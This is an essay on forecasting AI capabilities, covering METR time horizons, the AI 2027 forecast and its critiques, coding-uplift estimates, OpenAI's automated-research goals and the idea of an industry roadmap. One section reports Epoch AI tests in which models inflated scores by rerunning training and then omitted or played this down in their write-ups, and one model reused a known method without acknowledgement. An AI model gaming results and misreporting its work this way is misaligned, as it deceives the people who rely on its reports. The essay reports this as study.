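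Kwa and colleagues reply that the choice of tasks affects the level of the line more than its slope. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later found similar exponential trends in several other fields. But the rate varies. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, although Kwa and colleagues think errors in the time estimates for its easiest tasks explain part of the difference.

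A doubling may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore pass through nearly four doublings in that range with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder. This weakens comparisons between early and recent progress, but it doesn't explain the fast growth since o3, whose time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

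### How often the AI succeeds

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. In the original paper, horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they doubled about as fast, every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that it should take about two doublings, or 14 months at the original rate, for AI to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time.

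That argument works only if the gap stays the same size. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon, which was a little over an hour. Part of this gap arose because Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened its whole fitted curve. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

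Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and the task set is too small to measure horizons at that level. In its note on limits, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no mistakes in the tasks. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but nobody has enough data to check this.

### Running out of long tasks

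The confidence intervals are wide because recent models can do most of METR's tasks. Version 1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this version "nearly saturated" soon after its release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

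There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on a few machine learning problems. Errors in the human completion times may also inflate its horizon. METR estimated that correcting them would lower the horizon by 25–40%, but considered this estimate very uncertain.

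Errors of this size affect the forecast date of a milestone less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With horizons doubling every 131 days, that would move a forecast by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

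An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. METR estimated the human times for most of its longest tasks rather than measuring them. If it consistently overestimated them, some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 was not real. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, but could not test it without more data from METR.

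### From test results to real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons he derived from models' general benchmark scores with those in data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

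Part of this gap may depend on whose completion times are used to measure task length. When METR tested AI on its own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI's success rate was consistent with the contractors' times. If OpenAI's figures are based on how long its own experienced staff would take, this difference alone could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of about two to seven. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Using different people's completion times would not explain the slower growth, although four months is a short period.

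Tests of open-ended work also suggest that long time horizons overstate what AI can do. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

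Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the measure has flaws but still consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming. That view is reasonable as far as the rate of progress is concerned. But to predict a date, a forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon would be enough, which the trend doesn't show. Kokotajlo lowered his own requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

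### What a trend line leaves out

Farmer and Lafond's method allows for broken trends because some of the records they tested contain breaks. It gives the probability of a forecast error of a given size, but not what might cause the error or what anyone could do about it. The chip roadmap's red cells did provide that information. For example, researchers could learn from them about gate leakage years before chipmakers had to change materials.

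Kwa and colleagues write that training models to work as agents and automating AI research could speed up the AI trend, while slower growth in computing power could slow it down. They drew on their knowledge of how companies build AI, and a forecaster who had only the time horizons could not have identified these factors. Wright's law would help a little with slower growth in computing power, because a forecast based on computing power would slow down when investment did, unlike a trend line plotted against time.

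The meaning of a trend line's numbers also becomes unclear once they go beyond anything people have tested. In its note on limits, METR gives the example of an AI with a three-year time horizon. Such an AI might be able to replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR has no tasks in which the AI works with a person over several exchanges, so there is no correct answer. Someone who writes a milestone for the same point has to choose between the two meanings before giving it a date.

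## The AI 2027 forecast and its intermediate milestones

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI in March 2027 that can do all of the company's programming. That AI speeds up research so much that superintelligence follows within the year. The group also published a forecast explaining why 2027 was a plausible date for the programming AI.

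*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) calls this first step the "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to decide which research is worth doing. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when this would happen, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates with the second.

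### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first method extends METR's trend in time horizons at an 80% success rate. It starts from the 15-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and requires an estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median estimate was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland set his high because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and because METR timed people who did not already know the code.

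Both forecasters assumed the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. A working year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, or just over six years at that rate. Lifland gave steady growth a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so 16 doublings take about three years. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down.

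The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems than the public does. It also assumes that AI will speed up AI research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make research methods improve 8.5 times as fast, and the model phases in this effect as AI approaches that point. Several years of progress at the 2024 rate therefore fit into a much shorter time, and Lifland's median date was August 2027.

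### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that people worked on for up to eight hours. The forecasters counted it as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, found that the curve reached 1.5 in 2026, and then adjusted the date by judgement. Jurkovic's 80% range for the saturation date ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in January 2031.

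They then listed what an AI with that score would still be unable to do. Each of these gaps ends in a milestone strictly harder than the previous one, so the AI has to cross the gaps in order. The table gives the median number of months needed to cross each gap at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
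| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same with a vague description and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
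| Other gaps | Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model draws a length for each gap from a skewed distribution, adds up the draws, and repeats this many times. It also assumes that if one gap is long, the others probably will be too. Simply adding these medians would make the total too short, because the skew puts the mean above the median. Lifland's 80% range for feedback loops, for example, runs from 0.8 to 45 months, which implies a mean of about 21 months, more than three times his median.

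Most of the estimates had little data behind them. For feedback loops, Lifland first guessed that AI would fall back 1 to 18 months if it could no longer try several answers and keep the one with the best score. He guessed that this covered 5–50% of the difficulty of working without feedback, and that the earlier milestones would already have solved 50–90% of the problem. He then asked an AI model, o3-mini, to combine the three guesses. His written working also contains an error. If one part covers 5% of the difficulty, the whole is 20 times as large, but he wrote 10.

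METR had sorted its tasks by messiness, and Jurkovic found that AI's success on the messier tasks lagged its success on the cleaner ones by 15 months for short tasks and 7 months for long ones. A separate estimate, based on RE-Bench, gave a gap of 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic expected about half of that gap to have closed by then, leaving 6 to 12 months, but the published median was 3 months.

The next table gives the median forecast dates for a superhuman coder. The last row shows each forecaster's estimate after accounting for factors outside the models.

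| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

None of the overall medians was 2027. The scenario used that year because it was among the most likely single years, and a long tail of late dates can push the median later than the most likely year. Scoring *AI 2027* as though its authors had expected a superhuman coder by March 2027 would therefore misrepresent their forecast.

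### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch gave the time-horizon gap fewer months than Lifland or Jurkovic did. Its medians for the other gaps add up to 62 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic. Most of the disagreement was therefore about these other gaps, which had the least data, and using the same list of steps did little to resolve it.

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains FutureSearch's reasons. Changing 20,000 lines in a very large codebase may be a different kind of problem from making small changes, so a trend based on them may not carry over. Companies might need artificial training examples of such work, which are hard to produce. FutureSearch also expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, much more slowly than Lifland and Jurkovic expected. It thought the most likely unlisted obstacle was teamwork, because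 a group of agents has to agree on who does what and how to combine the results.

Schwarz and Lifland disagreed most about feedback. Schwarz argues that if a project takes people six months, researchers will need at least about six months to build an AI that can do it, because creating examples or checking the AI's work takes about that long. This would be a hard limit if AI had to learn long projects from complete examples, but it would matter much less if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones, as Lifland expected.

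The catch-all gap makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave "all other problems" too small a share when the list left out important causes. *Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who similarly objects that forecasters who use this method keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real programming, but concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence.

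### Curves that reach infinity and a wrong graph

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several of the errors but defended the main approach.

Much of the argument was about superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. With these settings, AI reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028. As titotal pointed out, the date would be the same if the starting time horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

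Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that anyone who assumes a lower starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling, because doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. This is consistent, but the date still depends heavily on how much faster each doubling is assumed to be, which is a matter of judgement. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the 45 months become 56. The forecasters later chose 8% as the median for their next model.

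They also give a reason to expect some acceleration. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the acceleration starts before AI can automate programming. Lifland guessed that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. Both sides agreed that there was only weak evidence on whether METR's data already showed it.

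In a more practical test, titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier, which made no sense. The cause was a bug in how the model phased in AI's help with research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code used √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast later by nine months.

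Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems, mostly in how the model treated diminishing returns to research. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the corrections together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid each critic $500.

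The scenario's best-known graph was also wrong. Its curve of rising time horizons was supposed to make each doubling 15% easier than the last, but a coding error made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier instead. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, cited new AI results that fell near the curve as support for their forecast, although the curve did not come from the forecasting model. They point out that the graph predicted faster growth in 2025 than the model did, so the correct curve would have made those results look more favourable to them. That is true, but readers who compared new results with the graph were still not testing the model.

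The critique's broadest objection was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. Lifland answers with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes years and is meant to benefit them throughout their career. If they ignore AI, they are in effect forecasting that it won't change that career much. This is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't show that a complicated model will forecast better than a simple one. Both sides accept that many different curves fit the past data and lead to very different dates.

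### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
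| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The miss on SWE-bench Verified was larger than it looks. The best score was already 72% at the start, so it had risen only 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario predicted.

AI's effect on research speed was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated it at the start. Their later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the scenario. In the meantime, METR had found in a randomized trial that experienced developers took longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

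Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so by that comparison they were on schedule. But they were growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the wrongly drawn graph, or about a third too slowly.

The overall grade also depends on how one averages the predictions. If each category counts equally, progress was at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on track. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures because they are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That is sensible, but the choice can move the forecast by a year. The scenario has AI automating programming in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. Dividing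 23 months by 0.84 gives July 2027, while dividing by 0.58 gives July 2028.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the group's estimate of AI progress to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed prediction on SWE-bench. Because the new estimate is based on a different set of predictions, the increase is weak evidence that AI progress sped up.

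One of the scenario's remaining tests now looks like a clear miss. A typical run of the model at the scenario's pace gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's November 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra was about one working week at a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% have been four to ten times shorter, which would put Astra's at 4 to 10 hours. METR has changed its tasks since the forecast, and companies may have better AI models in-house, but those differences would have to be very large to close the gap.

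### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025 the project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Its simulation starts in 2012 so that the project could check it against the past, and it accounts for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. The model still used time horizons to forecast when programming would be automated, but the target changed from the superhuman coder to a somewhat easier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI.

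The table shows how the overall medians moved. The first row is for the superhuman coder and the others are for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Dates for more general AI moved further. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both forecasters' medians for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Several newspapers overstated the change by comparing the new medians with 2027, the scenario's most likely year.

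The forecasts then moved earlier by almost as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the April 2026 revision mainly to faster growth in time horizons and partly to the success of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave some weight to researchers inside AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work.

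By August 2026 Kokotajlo's median was earlier than it had been when the scenario came out. Swings of about two years in each direction are small compared with the forecasters' stated uncertainty. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so if governments or companies slow it down, nobody will be able to score the forecasts fairly.

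### Coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives to time horizons in August 2026. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue to the level they would expect once AI has automated programming. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, which measures the improvement. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

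The next table shows what happens if one of these inputs changes.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The final threshold matters much less with uplift than with time horizons. Lifland's original range for the required horizon, from one month to 1,200 years, spans almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

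Most of the uncertainty is now about current uplift. The 1.04 figure is the low end of the range found in a METR study, 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this range is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Researchers can measure current uplift with better experiments, but nobody can yet check what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

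The growth rate is just as hard to estimate. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest survey followed an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers, who thought growth was slower. Exaggeration by survey respondents would distort the growth rate less than the level if it stayed constant, but it would make growth look too fast if it increased as AI became more popular inside the company.

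All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the same model converted them into dates.

### Did the list of gaps help?

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for general AI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he found the argument about gaps convincing. Lifland trusted the gaps method more than the time-horizon method because it accounted for each missing ability explicitly, rather than covering them all by requiring a longer horizon.

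The list also identified real difficulties. In METR's and Epoch AI's tests in late 2026, AI models still did poorly on open-ended work without feedback on whether they were succeeding. Lifland and FutureSearch had expected this feedback gap to take longer to close than any other specific gap beyond the time horizon, except that Lifland's estimate for cost and speed was slightly longer. A trend line fitted to automatically scored tasks would not have revealed this difficulty.

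There is much less reason to think the list of milestones made the forecast date more accurate. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that no existing benchmark could show when AI had crossed each gap, so nobody in 2026 could use the milestones to tell which estimates had been too long or too short. Lifland had plenty of price data for the cost-and-speed gap, but even that estimate contained a mistake in reasoning. He originally estimated 6.9 months, and after correcting the mistake he got about 9 months from one set of data and 22 from another.

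The forecasters' later choices also support this conclusion. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step had no real purpose, and *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes it partly to time pressure. Their next model dropped RE-Bench and replaced the separate gaps with one optional allowance. Since then, their revisions have come from measured trends and new judgements about how much ability is enough.

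Lifland also makes a cruder adjustment for unlisted obstacles by setting his own forecast later than the model's. In April 2025 the gaps method gave him December 2028, but he chose 2030 in case the model was flawed or left something out. Critics then found errors, and corrections published the following month moved the model's date to March 2030, a shift about as large as his adjustment. In January 2026 his forecast for the Automated Coder was again about a year and a half later than the model's. In August he made a smaller adjustment because he trusted the new model more, which gave January 2030, the same year he had forecast for a superhuman coder in April 2025.

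## Whether the AI industry could run a roadmap like the chipmakers'

The closest thing the AI industry has to a roadmap is a company's own dated goals, such as the two OpenAI announced in October 2025. AI 2027 is a forecast by people who don't decide what any company builds.

### OpenAI's two dates

On a livestream that month, chief executive Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written summary he called this a goal and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports. The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by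 the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the accounts differ on whether the dates were a possibility, a target or a forecast.

According to Hvylya, about six months before the first date Pachocki described the intern as a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the goal "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

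In support, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. These figures measure how much work the agents were given, not how much of it was useful. Success rates, which are better evidence, generally rose between January and July, although OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

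The definition allows for human direction but doesn't specify how much, or how often the system must succeed. Unlike the ITRS rule for dating a new chip generation, OpenAI's milestone had no numerical threshold, and OpenAI was the only judge. Altman announced the date only 11 months ahead, so meeting it is weak evidence of long-range foresight.

The 2028 goal is much more ambitious. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced.

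### What outside tests found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI that comes closer to the 2028 goal than to the intern. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run most AI) and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

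On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training and seemed to copy older techniques. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training time and counted only the legitimate part of the gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so the best of many runs can look like progress even if the method does nothing. The models' written reasoning shows that they recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

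Two newer models failed to match the SDPO paper even though they had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

The test used only one human invention for comparison, and it was a known success. Given 3,000 GPU-hours, many human researchers would also fail to match a paper chosen this way. High Learning Rate's *Research Agents Miss the Research* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which AI agents had six days to work on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents completed the engineering both times, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results.

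These findings are compatible with OpenAI's announcement. An AI that can do the engineering but has poor research judgement may well count as an intern under OpenAI's definition. It can also speed up a company's research without doing any of it alone. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's estimates of the pace of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

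### Five conditions for a shared roadmap

An industry roadmap needs many companies to plan around the same dates, so one company's goals don't qualify. Five conditions made this shared planning possible for chipmakers. AI's computing hardware meets most of them, but AI capabilities meet very few.

| Condition | Chip features | AI computing hardware | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed physical measure | Half-pitch | Number of chips, megawatts of power | None |
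| Suppliers must invest in step | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Shared pre-competitive research | SEMATECH, roadmap groups | Partly, through chip research | Little among leading companies |
| Published results | Surveys, measurable products | Partly | Selective |
| Theory linking inputs to outcomes | Geometry of shrinking | Computing power adds up predictably | Trends only |

Altman's 2025 announcement included a plan to run the automated researchers on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Planners can schedule this hardware much as chipmakers scheduled new factories. A data centre cannot open until its building, chips, cooling and electricity are all ready, so a supplier who finishes early has to wait for the others. A shared timetable would help these suppliers for the same reason it helped the makers of lithography machines and masks.

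An industry roadmap could also reveal plans that don't fit together. Suppose five companies each count on an extra gigawatt from a regional grid that can supply only three. Each plan looks feasible by itself, and the problem appears only when someone adds them up. The tables behind the chip roadmap's clock speeds also looked feasible individually. But even a feasible hardware schedule can fail if companies become unwilling to pay for it, as chipmakers did with 450-millimetre wafers.

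There is no agreed measure of AI capabilities. In June 2026 METR (2026) published time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but considered none of them a robust measurement of what the model could do. One candidate for a common unit is "effective compute", which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as how much more computing power an older model's methods would have needed to match a newer model. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds algorithms that need half as much, effective compute rises fourfold. Checking the figure directly would mean training a model with outdated methods at the larger scale, which would be very expensive. Effective compute also doesn't show which tasks the new model can do, whereas a half-pitch shows roughly how many features fit on a chip.

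AI also has no theory to guide it as geometry guided chip scaling. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten compared AI progress to Moore's law, a smooth curve that rests on many separate breakthroughs. He worried that further progress might need a fundamentally new technique that today's AI could not invent. The other two guests named different obstacles, according to 张's Chinese summary of the debate, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. John Schulman pointed to models' weak judgement in research and engineering, and Beren Millidge to the gap between doing well on benchmarks and working in the real world. By contrast, the chip roadmap's experts could usually agree on which cells were red, though they often failed to foresee the solutions.

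AI companies also have less need than chipmakers to coordinate with each other, because a company can adopt a new training method without waiting for a supplier. OpenAI describes research as a chain in which people design an improvement, build tests and infrastructure, catch bugs and add the result to a main training run, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. One company can coordinate these steps with a private plan.

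Rivalry limits what companies will share. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chipmakers had secrets too, but they could publish the feature size they needed without revealing how to achieve it.

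AI companies could cooperate most easily on measurement. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research by type of task, in the way the US government's O\*NET database classifies occupations. OpenAI used this scheme to sort its agents' work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and says it wants shared standards of measurement. If several companies reported success rates in the same categories, outsiders could compare the companies without learning their training methods.

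### Maps of warning signs

A roadmap could also leave out the dates and show which milestones make others possible. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to find early warnings of major AI advances, named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts for milestones on the way to some event. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. The organizers turn these limits into milestones.
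2. Have the experts draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B.
3. Look for milestones with many arrows leading out of them, or for a bottleneck that blocks the way to something important. These are the canaries.

Suppose the experts agree that an AI must be able to judge whether its own experiment worked before it can choose the next one, abandon a dead end or write an accurate report. That ability would then have three arrows leading out of it, which would make it a canary. It would still need a careful definition, because the models in Epoch AI's study seemed able to judge their results but reported them misleadingly anyway, even though they recognized that their reruns had inflated the scores.

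Unlike the list of gaps in the AI 2027 forecast, which AI had to cross in a fixed order, a graph can show that two abilities develop separately or that several routes lead to one of them. But its accuracy depends on how well the experts know those routes. Lithographers drawing such a graph in 2001 would probably have made EUV or one of its rivals a bottleneck for small features, but chipmakers got past that point with water immersion and repeated printing instead. A government that waited for a canary of this kind might get no warning.

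Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype, and an earlier paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), describes an initial implementation. They illustrate the method with election manipulation and with machines that match human abilities, but the graphs contain only their own suggestions, although the method requires a group of experts. They also warn that it is difficult to estimate how future advances will affect each other, and that numbers could give a false sense of certainty on very broad questions. But nobody can score the map without numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional forecasts would help because they specify how much each milestone should change the probability of the final event.

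Anthropic already has something like an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. In a public report in August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speed-up at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When estimates of a speed-up can range from 1.1 to 2.9, a precise threshold does little to settle whether a warning was due.

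### Helping governments or setting a pace

Supporters of public milestones want governments to have time to prepare. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that some harms may be too great to deal with afterwards, and that surveys of expected dates don't show officials what to watch for. They would use canaries, or early warning signs, to decide when to consult citizens about a coming technology. OpenAI also thinks the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

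The main argument against a shared timetable is that companies might try to beat its dates. Chipmakers did this with their roadmap, and the committee kept moving the dates earlier. OpenAI already directs its work toward its two dated goals, which Altman called the "core thrust of our research program". If an industry roadmap gave 2028 for an automated researcher, a rival might aim for 2027. A map of canaries could have a similar effect even without dates, because a milestone that unlocks many others is attractive to invest in.

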